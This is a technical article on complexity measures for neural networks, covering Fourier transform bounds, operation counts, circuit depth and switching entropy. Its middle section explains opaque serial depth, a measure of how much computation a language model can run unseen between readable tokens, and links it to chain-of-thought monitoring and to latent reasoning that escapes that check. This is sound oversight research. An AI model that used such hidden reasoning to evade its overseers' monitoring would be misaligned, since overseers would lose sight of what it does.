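OpenAI solved the problem for the Fourier transform on 24 November 2026. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved that a transform of length N needs at least on the order of N·√(log N) gates, even if the circuit can use arbitrary constants and have any depth. OpenAI also proved that N·(log N)^(1/2+ε) gates suffice for any ε > 0, so the FFT's N log N is not optimal. The proof assistant Lean has checked both bounds. The proof of the lower bound shows that any matrix computed by a small circuit is the sum of a low-rank matrix and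 a matrix with few non-zero entries, and that the Fourier matrix is not such a sum.

The practical gain is small. By Maier's estimate, the new method could save at most a factor of four or five on a million samples, before accounting for its unknown constant factors. The model also allows very large constants and doesn't count data movement.

Earlier bounds relied on extra restrictions. Morgenstern proved in 1973 that the transform needs at least ½·n·log₂n gates if no constant exceeds 1 in absolute value. For n = 1,024 that is 5,120 gates, half of the 10,240 two-input gates in the FFT. *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) explains the proof and its main weakness. Each gate can at most double the largest determinant of any square block in a matrix that represents the computation. The Fourier matrix has determinant n^(n/2) in absolute value, so computing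 the transform takes at least ½·n·log₂n gates. The weakness is that dividing the matrix by √n reduces this determinant to 1, and the method then gives no useful bound.

Many attempts to prove stronger bounds use matrix rigidity, the number of entries that must change to reduce a matrix to a given rank. A matrix that is not rigid has a small circuit, because it equals a low-rank matrix plus a few corrections. Conversely, *Spiky Rank and Its Applications to Rigidity and Circuits* (2026) recounts Valiant's theorem that sufficiently rigid matrices have no linear-size circuits of logarithmic depth. Random matrices are rigid with high probability, but the rigidity proven for explicit matrices is still well below what Valiant's theorem requires. *Superlogarithmic-Rank Matrix Rigidity for the Walsh-Hadamard Transform* (Alman, 2026) gives the first proof for an explicit matrix family that a constant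 fraction of entries must change to reduce the rank to somewhat above log N.

None of these results gives a useful lower bound on the number of operations a trained weight matrix needs, because no formula describes its entries. In practice, we can get an upper bound by counting the operations in the best known factorisation.

### Older measures that make linear steps free

Complexity theorists left linear steps out of their counts long before Janik and Witaszczyk did, for other reasons. In the 1950s, Alexander Ostrowski studied polynomial evaluation without counting additions or multiplications by constants. The resulting measure, nonscalar complexity, counts only multiplications in which both factors depend on the input and divisions by quantities that depend on the input.

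Cyclic convolution, for example, combines two lists a and b of length d into the sums c_k = Σ a_j b_(k−j), where the indices wrap around. *Partial Homogenization and the Structure of Optimal Algebraic Algorithms* (2026) shows that every circuit for it needs at least d nonscalar multiplications and divisions, and that over the complex numbers any circuit with exactly d must be based on the Fourier transform. Such a circuit transforms both lists, multiplies them entry by entry and transforms the result back. For d = 1,024, the nonscalar complexity is 1,024, but the three FFTs add 15,360 multiplications, for a total of 16,384. Minimizing the nonscalar count therefore leads to the right algorithm, but the count omits about 94 per cent of that algorithm's multiplications.

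Leaving out additions can also reverse a comparison. The usual method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight products and four additions. Strassen's method takes seven products and 18 additions, so it has lower nonscalar complexity but uses more than twice as many operations. On large n × n matrices, Strassen's method applies the same steps to smaller and smaller blocks and ends up using fewer operations in total. Products and total operations then grow with the same power of n. Maier notes that OpenAI proved, in the same November release, that this power is exactly 9/4 for the best possible methods.

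The Boolean version is multiplicative complexity, which counts AND gates and makes XOR and NOT free. The majority of three bits costs one AND gate, because it equals

((x XOR y) AND (x XOR z)) XOR x.

This count is useful in cryptography because, in some protocols for computing on secret data, the parties can evaluate XOR gates with almost no work, but each AND gate requires communication or encryption.

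A step that is linear in one of these measures may not be linear in the other. XOR is linear over bits because it is addition modulo 2, but over the real numbers it equals x + y − 2xy, which is not linear. Parity therefore has multiplicative complexity zero for any number of bits, but a ReLU network needs at least one neuron to compute XOR, even when linear maps are not counted.

Ten ReLU neurons can compute the parity of 1,024 bits if wires may skip layers. If s is the number of ones, replacing s with |s − 512| preserves its parity and brings it into the range from 0 to 512. Repeating this with 256, 128, and so on down to 2 leaves a number t that is 0, 1 or 2, and the parity is 1 − |t − 1|. This takes ten absolute values, each of which needs one neuron because |z| = 2·ReLU(z) − z. The same function has multiplicative complexity zero, needs at most ten neurons if real linear maps aren't counted,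 and needs 3,069 AND and OR gates if NOT gates aren't counted.

Conversely, adding two 32-bit numbers contributes nothing to the real-valued count, but a standard binary adder uses 32 AND gates because carrying is not linear over bits.

### Four rules for the cost

The table shows the results of applying four rules to the linear parts of f, the 1000→10→1000 pair and the Fourier transform. The multiplication count is one per wire for f and the number of multiplications in the FFT for the transform.

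| Rule | XOR network f | 1000→10→1000 pair | Fourier transform, length 1,024 | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 0 | 0 | Isolating nonlinearity |
| Multiplications | 6 | 20,000 | 5,120 | Estimating the work of running the network |
| Rank | 1 + 1 | 10 | 1,024 | Finding bottlenecks |
| Bits to describe the matrix | 18 | 320,000 | A short formula | Measuring storage, or what training had to determine |

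Counting linear layers as zero works well for comparing two stages in the training of one network, because the linear arithmetic is the same in both. Splitting or merging linear layers also leaves the total unchanged. But the rule is unsuitable for comparing a network with an algorithm such as the FFT, which would count as zero because all its operations are linear. The rule also needs a limit on precision, because a linear layer can pack many bits into one number, as the inner-product circuit does.

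Counting operations is the natural way to compare different architectures, or to compare a network with a hand-written algorithm. The count should come with the factorisation it is based on, because collapsing the narrow pair in the table into one matrix multiplies the number of operations by 50.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A rank-r matrix that maps n numbers to m numbers can be split into two factors that together take r(n + m) multiplications, so low rank guarantees a low multiplication count. But some high-rank matrices also need little computation. The identity matrix, for example, has full rank and needs none. Rank also fails to distinguish f from the oversized network g, because every hidden neuron in both takes x + y as input, so all their weight matrices have rank 1. Trained matrices rarely have exactly low rank, so using this measure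 requires deciding which small directions to ignore.

Counting bits distinguishes matrices of the same size that contain different amounts of information. All nine weights and biases of f, including the output bias of zero, lie between −2 and 1, so two bits each are enough. The narrow pair takes 320,000 bits at 16 bits per weight. A Fourier matrix with a million entries can be described by a one-line formula, but a random matrix of the same size with entries of +1 and −1 takes about a million bits. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so comparisons are fair only if they use the same language throughout.

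### Effective dimension as a companion measure

If all the neurons in a layer stay on, a measure of switching returns zero, even if the layer's outputs describe the input in detail. To cover this case, Janik and Witaszczyk pair their complexity measure with an effective dimension, which describes how many directions a layer's outputs spread over.

1. Run the dataset through the network and record the layer's C outputs for each input.
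2. Compute the covariance matrix of these outputs and its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_C, which are the variances along the principal directions.
3. Divide each by their sum, so that r_i = λ_i/(λ₁ + … + λ_C).
4. Compute

effective dimension = exp(−Σ r_i ln r_i).

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the formula gives exactly k. It needs no cut-off, unlike the usual count of the directions that explain, say, 95 per cent of the variance. For convolutional layers, Janik and Witaszczyk treat each image position as a separate sample, so the dimension cannot exceed the number of channels.

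On the four bit pairs, the hidden layer of f returns (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of these outputs are about 0.639 and 0.049, and the effective dimension is 1.29. Before the ReLU, the two neurons' values differ only by a constant, so the effective dimension is exactly 1.

Janik and Witaszczyk computed effective dimensions for a 56-layer image classifier. On ordinary datasets, the dimension rose with depth except for a drop near the output. Harder datasets gave higher values in the last block. Networks that had memorised random labels had high dimensions in the last block but low ones before it.

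The formula can give different values for networks that compute the same function. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of f's second neuron by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 lowers the effective dimension from 1.29 to 1.05. Splitting the first neuron into two copies, as in g, lowers it from 1.29 to 1.21. Comparisons therefore need a fixed scale for the neurons.

Effective dimension also cannot substitute for measuring a linear layer's complexity. The Fourier transform, divided by √D, only rotates the data and leaves every eigenvalue of its covariance unchanged. A measure that assigns linear layers zero complexity and reports effective dimension alongside would therefore give the same result with or without the transform.

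### Attention heads

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain pairs of linear maps that are easy to miscount. In an attention head, the value matrix V turns the vector at each position into a shorter one. The head then takes a weighted average of these over positions, and the output matrix O maps the result back to full width. With weights a_j, the head's output is

O(Σ a_j V x_j) = Σ a_j (OV) x_j.

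The head as a whole is not linear, because the weights a_j depend on the input. But V and O act only through their product OV, because there is no activation function between them and the averaging is across positions. A bias on the values just adds a constant to the output, since the weights a_j add up to 1.

In the smallest version of GPT-2, the model has width 768 and each head has width 64. The product has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but its rank is at most 64. The two factors together have 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 parameters. Counting the entries of the product therefore overstates both the storage and the work per position by a factor of six.

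Even 98,304 slightly overstates how many numbers training determined. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, replacing V by MV and O by OM⁻¹ leaves the product OV unchanged. Subtracting the 4,096 entries of M leaves 94,208 independent numbers. Because the product doesn't change with M, it is better for studying what the head does, while the factors are better for counting operations.

A transformer adds each head's output to the original vector, which can make rank overstate the computation here too. For a position that attends only to itself, the combined map is the identity plus OV. This sum usually has rank 768, although it takes only 768 more additions than applying OV alone.

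The query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights, can also be multiplied into a single matrix when no operation comes between them. Many recent models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so one fixed matrix can't replace the pair.

### Why extra linear layers matter in training

A stack of linear layers can compute the same functions as one sufficiently wide linear layer, but training may select a different function. *Linear Neural Network Layers Promote Learning Single- and Multiple-Index Models* (Parkinson, Ongie and Willett, 2023) studies networks with L − 1 linear layers followed by a ReLU and an output sum. It defines the representation cost R_L(f) of a function f as 1/L times the smallest sum of squared weights with which such a network can compute f. Weight decay, a common training method, penalises the sum of squared weights.

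Splitting a matrix changes which matrices are cheap. The singular values σ_i of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its input along its principal directions. Written as a product of k factors, the matrix needs squared weights of at least

k·Σ σ_i^(2/k).

As single layers, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 and a matrix with singular values √2 and 0 both have squared weights that sum to 2. When each is split into ten linear layers, the smallest possible sum is 20 for the first and about 10.7 for the second. Weight decay then strongly favours the second matrix, which uses only one direction.

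Parkinson and colleagues extend this to functions. The rank of a function is the number of independent directions in which it varies. Formally, it is the rank of the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient. They prove that

R₂(f)^(2/L) ≤ R_L(f) ≤ rank(f)^((L−2)/L) · R₂(f)^(2/L).

For a function of rank 1, such as the XOR network f, the two bounds coincide. Higher rank can raise the cost. If R₂ = 16 and L = 4, a rank-1 function has a cost of exactly 4, while a rank-4 function can have a cost of up to 8. As L grows, the lowest-cost functions that fit the training data get closer to rank 1.

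In one experiment, Parkinson and colleagues trained networks on data from a function on the plane that varied in only one direction. A network with L = 2 fitted the points but did not recover this structure, while one with L = 4 nearly did. Reducing the inputs to their direction of largest variance before training did not work, because the function varied in a different direction. Effective dimension has the same limitation because it measures where the activations vary, whether or not the output depends on that variation.

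The theory covers linear layers before a single ReLU layer, so its application to deeper networks is less certain, though there is some experimental evidence. In a 2020 NeurIPS paper, single layers expanded into several linear ones performed better than the compact layers trained directly. According to the published NeurIPS review, the results are convincing but need tests on standard architectures and a theoretical explanation. After training, one can multiply the expanded layers together and run the compact network, so researchers should specify whether an operation count is for the network before or after this step.

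Training linear networks can be easy or extremely hard, depending on which wires are present. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, explain that a fully connected stack can represent exactly the matrices whose rank is at most its narrowest width. Finding the best of these matrices is a standard regression problem that can be solved efficiently. When arbitrary wires may be missing, optimal training becomes as hard as solving general systems of polynomial inequalities. Such a network is a linear circuit with undetermined constants, and training it means finding the matrix that best fits the data among those the circuit can compute. Multiplying the ten stages of the FFT together is routine, but no known method efficiently fits the weights of every sparse layout, even when the layout is given.

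## Measure depth as the longest chain of operations

Counting operations ignores their order. A thousand additions that can all run at once have the same size as a thousand that each depend on the previous result, but the first group has depth 1 and the second has depth 1,000. For neural networks, the number of layers is the usual proxy for depth.

Layer count is an unreliable measure of depth because "layer" has no fixed meaning. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, ask whether a normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard size, is a layer of its own, and whether an attention layer should count as deeper than a linear one. Merging a stack of linear layers also changes the layer count without changing the function. Circuit depth avoids these problems because it is the depth of the shallowest circuit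 that computes the function, however the programmer divided the work into layers. It also measures parallel running time, since with one processor per gate, a circuit of depth d takes time proportional to d, and adding more processors doesn't make it faster.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know how much reasoning a language model can do without writing it down. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and many write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Developers can check the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. How much this check can reveal depends partly on how long a computation the model can run between tokens.

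### Gates, precision and size

The definition allows two kinds of gate, each of which adds 1 to the depth:

- any associative operation on two real numbers, such as addition, multiplication, maximum or minimum;
- any function of one real number made of analytic pieces, which are pieces that a power series can describe. ReLU, the sigmoid and the square root all qualify.

Counting a sigmoid as one step is a simplification, because a Boolean circuit that works with B-bit numbers needs depth of order log B to evaluate enough terms of the sigmoid's power series. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the same fixed B for every operation, so this factor is a constant and they leave it out.

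Fixing the precision also prevents a circuit from reducing its depth by packing a large input into one number. With unlimited precision, a circuit could pack 1,000 input bits into one number by multiplying them by different powers of 2 (one step) and adding the results (ten steps). A single piecewise function of that number could then compute any function of the original bits, so every function of 1,000 bits would have depth at most 12. With 32-bit numbers, each wire can hold at most 32 bits. An architecture with far more precision than usual therefore needs separate treatment.

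A lookup table, which tests for each possible input separately and joins the tests with ORs, is another shortcut. For a function of 100 bits, its depth is about 108, made up of one level of NOTs, seven of ANDs and up to 100 of ORs. The depth is the same even if the network that computes the function runs for a million consecutive steps. To exclude such tables, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the network's number of parameters. This restriction hardly matters for today's transformers. The longest input to Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has about 590,000 bits, so a lookup table would be far deeper than the network.

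Limiting circuit size to "polynomial in the number of parameters" doesn't constrain a single network, because every finite size is below some polynomial. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed cap of 10^26 gates.

### Depth between interpretable points

To define opaque serial depth, we treat all the computation a model does on a prompt, including every forward pass that produces a token, as one circuit. We mark the nodes whose contents people can understand, always including the inputs and outputs. Each marked node is a function of the nearest marked nodes before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest circuit depth among these functions.

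If every written token counts as interpretable, a transformer's opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass, no matter how long its chain of thought is. The pass for the last token is the deepest because it attends to the most tokens.

Finding the shallowest circuit is likely to be intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute an upper bound. The network is already a circuit, except that some of its operations have too many inputs. Their algorithm corrects for this:

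1. Write the network as a graph of operations and mark the interpretable nodes.
2. Start at a marked node and trace back through every operation that feeds into it.
3. Add the depth of each operation along the way. Moving or reshaping data adds 0, an elementary operation on each number separately adds 1, and an associative operation over n numbers adds log₂ n, rounded up.
4. Where paths branch, keep the largest total. Stop each path at the next marked node.
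5. Repeat from every marked node and report the largest result.

The logarithm comes from adding numbers in pairs. Six numbers become three, then two, then one, so their sum takes three steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm on a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons and one output, leaving out biases.

| Layer | Multiply by weights | Add the products | ReLU | Depth |
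|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output layer | 1 | 2 | none | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

For the XOR network f, again without biases, the hidden layer takes one step to multiply, one to add two products and one for the ReLU. The output layer takes one step to multiply and one to add, so the depth is 3 + 2 = 5. Including the bias as a third term in the sum would make the depth 6, but the bias can go in the ReLU gate instead, because ReLU(z − 1) is itself a piecewise function of one number.

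The same rule gives the oversized network g a depth of 7, because adding up five hidden neurons takes three steps. Both numbers are too high. Since f and g depend on their inputs only through x + y, one addition followed by one piecewise function can compute either of them, so the depth is at most 2. XOR on bits alone needs only one gate, because x + y − 2xy is an associative operation. The algorithm misses these shorter computations because it follows the network as written.

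Under this rule, a linear layer with n inputs adds 1 + log₂ n (rounded up) to the depth, although other measures count it as zero. Depth and size can also rank linear layers in opposite orders. The fast Fourier transform on 1,024 numbers, written as ten sparse layers, has depth 20 if each complex operation counts as one gate. The same transform written as a single dense matrix has depth 11 but about 50 times as many wires.

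### The upper bounds for Gemma 3

A transformer block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward network. The Gemma 3 models apply normalisation before and after each. Let D be the width of the model, H the width of an attention head, F the width of the feed-forward network's hidden layer, and T the number of tokens that attention covers. The depth of one block is as follows, with all logarithms to base 2 and rounded up.

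| Part of the block | Depth | Gemma 3 1B, T = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Four normalisations | 4·(6 + log D) | 68 |
| Attention | 15 + 2 log D + 2 log H + 2 log T | 71 |
| Feed-forward network | 4 + log D + log F | 28 |
| Two additions that carry earlier values forward | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 45 + 7 log D + 2 log H + log F + 2 log T | 169 |

Attention contributes two of the log T terms because it sums over all tokens twice, once to normalize the attention weights to total 1 and once to average the values. The four weight matrices on the longest path through the block contribute 50 of the 169 steps, and the feed-forward network's activation function contributes one.

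In 22 of the 26 blocks of Gemma 3 1B, attention covers only the last 512 tokens. The other four cover the whole text, so each has depth 151 + 2 log T. Reading in the tokens, the final normalisation and the output layer add 48. The total is

22·169 + 4·(151 + 2 log T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 log T.

At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, log T is 15 and the bound is 4,490. The larger models can read about 128,000 tokens.

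| Model | Blocks | Formula | Bound at maximum length | Automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The last column comes from a program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released. It applies the algorithm to a network's code and takes seconds, while a calculation by hand can take hours. Its results are about 28 per cent higher than those calculated by hand, partly because it separately counts steps such as adding a bias.

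The bound divided by the number of blocks is between 173 and 188 for all four models. Counting layers would have ranked networks this similar in nearly the same order, so circuit depth is most useful for comparing networks with different designs.

### How depth grows in different architectures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive asymptotic upper bounds on depth for several network designs. In these bounds, L is the number of layers, D the width, T the number of tokens and T_cot the number of reasoning steps.

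| Architecture | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Transformer with continuous latent reasoning | O(L·T_cot·(log T + log D)) |

Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps to the bound for Gemma 3 1B. In a recurrent network, each token's state depends on the previous token's state, so a path can run through every token as well as up through the layers. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token. If people can't interpret these vectors, the passes join into one long path. For a model the size of Gemma 3 1B, 1,000 such passes would have a depth of about 4.5 million.

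If a model can store uninterpretable vectors in a memory that persists between conversations, its depth has no bound in terms of L, T and D, because the model can keep processing what it stored earlier.

The bound for recurrent networks is too high for some of them. Suppose the state changes by h → ah + b at each token, where a and b depend on the token but not on h. Two updates in a row then merge into one of the same form, as two linear layers do. A circuit can combine the updates in pairs, then pair the results, and so on, so 1,000 updates take ten rounds instead of 1,000. This method wouldn't work with a ReLU between the updates. Sheffield and colleagues note that Mamba, a recurrent architecture, has only moderately higher circuit depth than a transformer, even though programs usually run it one token at a time.

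It is less clear how depth compares between dense models and mixture-of-experts models, which contain many feed-forward networks side by side and send each token to only a few of them. The calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models likely have lower depth, but about two thirds of the gap is due to their design having 28 layers and Gemma having 48. They also evaluated their design on much shorter texts, though this contributes little to the gap.

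A later comparison found the opposite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used the same calculator and reported a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, against 13,750 for a dense version with more total parameters. But the first number includes the depth of sorting tokens by expert, which the program does for efficiency and later undoes. Computing the function doesn't require this sort, so the calculator's numbers don't settle the question.

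### What the numbers leave open

Even for one network, the bound depends heavily on the gate set. Sheffield and colleagues allow any function of two 32-bit values as a gate and get 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of 4,490. Part of the saving comes from multiplying by weights and adding the first products in a single gate. They also pack two 16-bit values into one wire and compute normalisation factors alongside the matrix multiplications. For standard transformers, their approximate formula is

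L·(4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

again with logarithms rounded up. For models with secret designs, they recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated in the same way.

The true depth of Gemma 3 1B could be far below 4,490. A simple lower bound is only 15 levels, the minimum that two-input gates need to combine 32,768 tokens if an output depends on all of them.

The choice of interpretable points can matter even more. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, generates text by revising a block of tokens up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on both the current tokens and vectors that people can't read directly. If these intermediate states count as opaque, Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the states count as interpretable, the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma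 4 model. To test whether something readable could replace the vectors, they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position. This did not lower the model's scores on capability benchmarks, and the most likely tokens were mostly guesses at the final text.

Sheffield and colleagues would still count DiffusionGemma as deep, because they decide what is interpretable from the design and training method alone. They count a node as interpretable only if it starts out producing human-readable material learned in pre-training, and developers don't add new kinds of output or retrain the model to read its tokens as another kind of data. Depth can therefore be calculated before training begins. One drawback is that a chain of thought still counts as interpretable even if ordinary training later makes it unreadable. The two groups also disagree about models that pass on a weighted mixture of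 tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the mixtures interpretable, while Sheffield and colleagues do not, so their depth figures for 1,000 steps differ by a factor of about 1,000.

Finally, a network may not use all the depth its architecture allows. The calculator needs only the architecture, so it gives a trained network and a random one the same number, whatever the trained one has learned. If every weight in Gemma 3 1B were zero, its output would never change and its true depth would be zero, but the calculator would still report 5,728.

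Available depth can also come from trivial computations, as it does in the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each of the model's 61 layers repeats a normalisation procedure many times in two places. This adds about 100 steps in each place, or about 12,200 in total. Each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high result as a flaw in their measure, because these steps can't carry out any significant reasoning.

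### Transformers as constant-depth threshold circuits

Theorists had already used circuit depth to study transformers, but with different gates. TC⁰ is the class of function families that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers belong to this class if each vector they compute fits into c·log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. For a transformer with d layers, the circuit has depth

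3 + (9 + 2a)d,

where a is the depth of a threshold circuit that adds n numbers.

The proof replaces most of the network with lookup tables. A function of c·log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a table of polynomial size can compute it in depth 3. Each layer needs three tables: one for the attention scores, one to weight the vectors and one for everything after attention. It also needs two additions over all tokens, each of depth a, so the depth per layer is 9 + 2a. One more table is needed to read in the tokens. Unlike in the Gemma formulas, the depth does not grow with the length of the text, because threshold gates can take any number of inputs.

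Merrill and Sabharwal also show that one algorithm with very little memory can write out the circuit for every n, so the circuits can't have unrelated answers built in. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that TC⁰ circuits of this kind can't solve every problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm. If that is true, no such transformer can solve systems of linear equations exactly at every size in one pass. The theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as in a chain of thought.

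The limit depends on the assumed precision. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), constant-depth transformers with a constant number of bits per value can compute only families in AC⁰, which allows AND, OR and NOT gates but no threshold gates. Parity is not in AC⁰, so these transformers cannot compute it. With precision that grows with n, the limit is TC⁰ again, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends this limit to precision far beyond what is practical.

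Like other asymptotic results, these theorems imply little about one fixed network. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers may still solve hard problems when n is small, and a large enough lookup table can compute in constant depth any function whose input length is bounded.

The polynomial sizes can also be enormous. A vector in Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. An attention score depends on two such vectors, so its lookup table would have 2^36,864 entries. For n = 32,768, that is about n^2,458, which is polynomial in n but impossible to build. A more careful construction could use far fewer gates, but the theorem holds without one.

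Proving that a network needs its depth is harder still. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) attributes this to the fact that two ReLU neurons can replace a threshold gate. For a whole-number sum s and threshold t, ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t) is 1 if s is at least t and 0 otherwise. A proof that some yes-or-no function needs deep ReLU networks would therefore show that it also needs deep threshold circuits. Complexity theorists have not proved this for any explicit function beyond a small constant depth.

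## Measure how neurons switch on real data

A depth bound calculated from an architecture does not change with training. Running the network on data and recording which neurons switch on gives a number that training can change. Janik and Witaszczyk do this with switching entropy, which they call the entropy of nonlinearity.

### From one neuron to a network

Each neuron gets a binary variable z, which is 1 when the neuron is on and passes its weighted sum along, and 0 when it is off and returns zero. If the neuron is on for a share p of the inputs in a dataset, its entropy in bits is

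H(Z) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a neuron's on/off state is 1 bit if the neuron is on for half the inputs, 0.08 bits if it is on for 1 per cent of them, and zero if it is always on or always off, because its state then doesn't vary with the input. On this dataset, an always-on neuron acts as a linear map, and deleting an always-off neuron doesn't change any output.

For a layer of C neurons, the measure is the joint entropy of all the variables,

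H(Z₁, …, Z_C) = −Σ p(z₁, …, z_C) log₂ p(z₁, …, z_C),

where the sum runs over all activation patterns. The value lies between 0 and C bits. Two neurons that always switch together add no more than one of them would alone.

The value for a network is the sum over its layers. Janik and Witaszczyk also define a joint entropy over all neurons in all layers, which would not count the same switching twice. But the joint entropy is much harder to estimate in a deep network, and the layers of a convolutional network cover different numbers of image positions, so their patterns don't match one to one.

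Two further quantities help to interpret the entropy. The normalised total correlation,

T = (ΣH(Z_i) − H(Z₁, …, Z_C)) / ΣH(Z_i),

is 0 if the neurons switch independently and close to 1 if many neurons all switch together. Rearranging the formula gives

H(Z₁, …, Z_C) = (1 − T)·ΣH(Z_i),

so a layer's entropy can rise for two reasons: its neurons may each switch more evenly, or they may switch more independently of each other. The average linearity is the mean share of inputs on which a neuron is on. It distinguishes always-on neurons from always-off ones, which entropy does not, and it is cheap to compute because it ignores correlations.

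### XOR on four equally likely inputs

On the four bit pairs, the first neuron of the XOR network f receives 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the second receives −1, 0, 0 and 1. Three of these eight numbers are zero, so the result depends on whether zero counts as on.

If only positive numbers count as on, the four inputs give the patterns (off, off), (on, off), (on, off) and (on, on). The three distinct patterns have probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. If zero also counts as on, the first neuron is always on and the second is off only at (0,0), so the entropy is 0.81 bits. The table also shows the oversized network g.

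| | f, zero is off | f, zero is on | g, zero is off | g, zero is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching entropy (bits) | 1.5 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| Sum of single-neuron entropies (bits) | 1.62 | 0.81 | 2.43 | 0.81 |
| Normalised total correlation | 0.08 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Average linearity | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The entropy is the same for f and g because duplicate neurons and always-off neurons don't create new patterns. Rescaling a neuron by a positive factor doesn't change the entropy either, because the neuron's input keeps the same sign. But effective dimension changes under both duplication and rescaling.

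Published definitions differ on whether a neuron is on when its input is exactly zero. Janik and Witaszczyk count zero as on in their text, while Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Analysis of Transformation Complexity of ReLU DNNs*, count only positive numbers as on. Counting zero as on fits the idea of nonlinearity better, because then a neuron switches only if it cuts off a negative number. Suppose we add a second hidden layer to f that passes both outputs of the first directly through ReLUs. These ReLUs do nothing, since their inputs are never negative. The total stays at 0.81 bits if zero counts as on, but doubles from 1.5 to 3 bits if zero counts as off.

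Anyone who records a neuron's output instead of its input has to count zero as off, because the ReLU outputs zero for both negative inputs and inputs of exactly zero. Inputs of exactly zero are rare in a trained network with arbitrary real weights, but they do occur. For example, a neuron in a first layer with zero biases receives exactly zero from every all-black patch of an image.

Numbers near zero cause a similar problem. Adding 0.001 to the bias of f's first neuron changes the output by only 0.001, but it lowers the entropy from 1.5 to 0.81 bits if zero counts as off. The measure doesn't depend on how much a neuron cuts off, so clipping −0.001 counts as much as clipping −1,000.

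### Estimating the entropy of many neurons

Joint entropy can be estimated by counting how often each pattern occurs. This works for f, but a layer of 64 neurons has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns, so every sample may have a different one. The estimate is then log₂ n bits for n samples, whatever the network has learned.

Even small networks reach this point. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes networks with three hidden layers that classify MNIST handwritten digits, with each image reduced to ten numbers. On 10,000 test images, the number of distinct patterns was 12 per cent of the number of images when each layer had 7 neurons, 74 per cent with 15 and 95 per cent with 25. Standard small-sample corrections did not fix estimates of how much the patterns reveal about the digit. Where nearly every sample had its own pattern, one correction overshot by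 more than five bits on average, and three others barely changed the result.

*Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs* (2025) reports that pattern entropy on a grid of points levels off in wide networks, and attributes this to new patterns forming outside the data. The entropy more likely levels off because it reaches this ceiling, which depends on the number of grid points. At width 1,024, there were 9,998 patterns and the entropy was 9.210, which is also the natural logarithm of 10,000.

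One response is to give up on the full joint distribution. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025), which calls estimating it from samples intractable, keeps only neurons whose individual entropy exceeds a threshold and considers the patterns among those. Janik and Witaszczyk instead use a method that Janik (2019), in *Entropy from Machine Learning*, developed for data in which no pattern repeats. It relies on the chain rule,

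H(Z₁, …, Z_C) = H(Z₁) + H(Z₂ | Z₁) + … + H(Z_C | Z₁, …, Z_(C−1)),

in which each term is the uncertainty that remains about one neuron once the earlier ones are known. A classifier can estimate each term:

1. Put the neurons in any fixed order and record their on/off states for every sample.
2. Calculate the first neuron's entropy from the share of samples on which it is on.
3. For each later neuron, train a classifier on part of the data to predict the neuron's state from the states of all earlier neurons.
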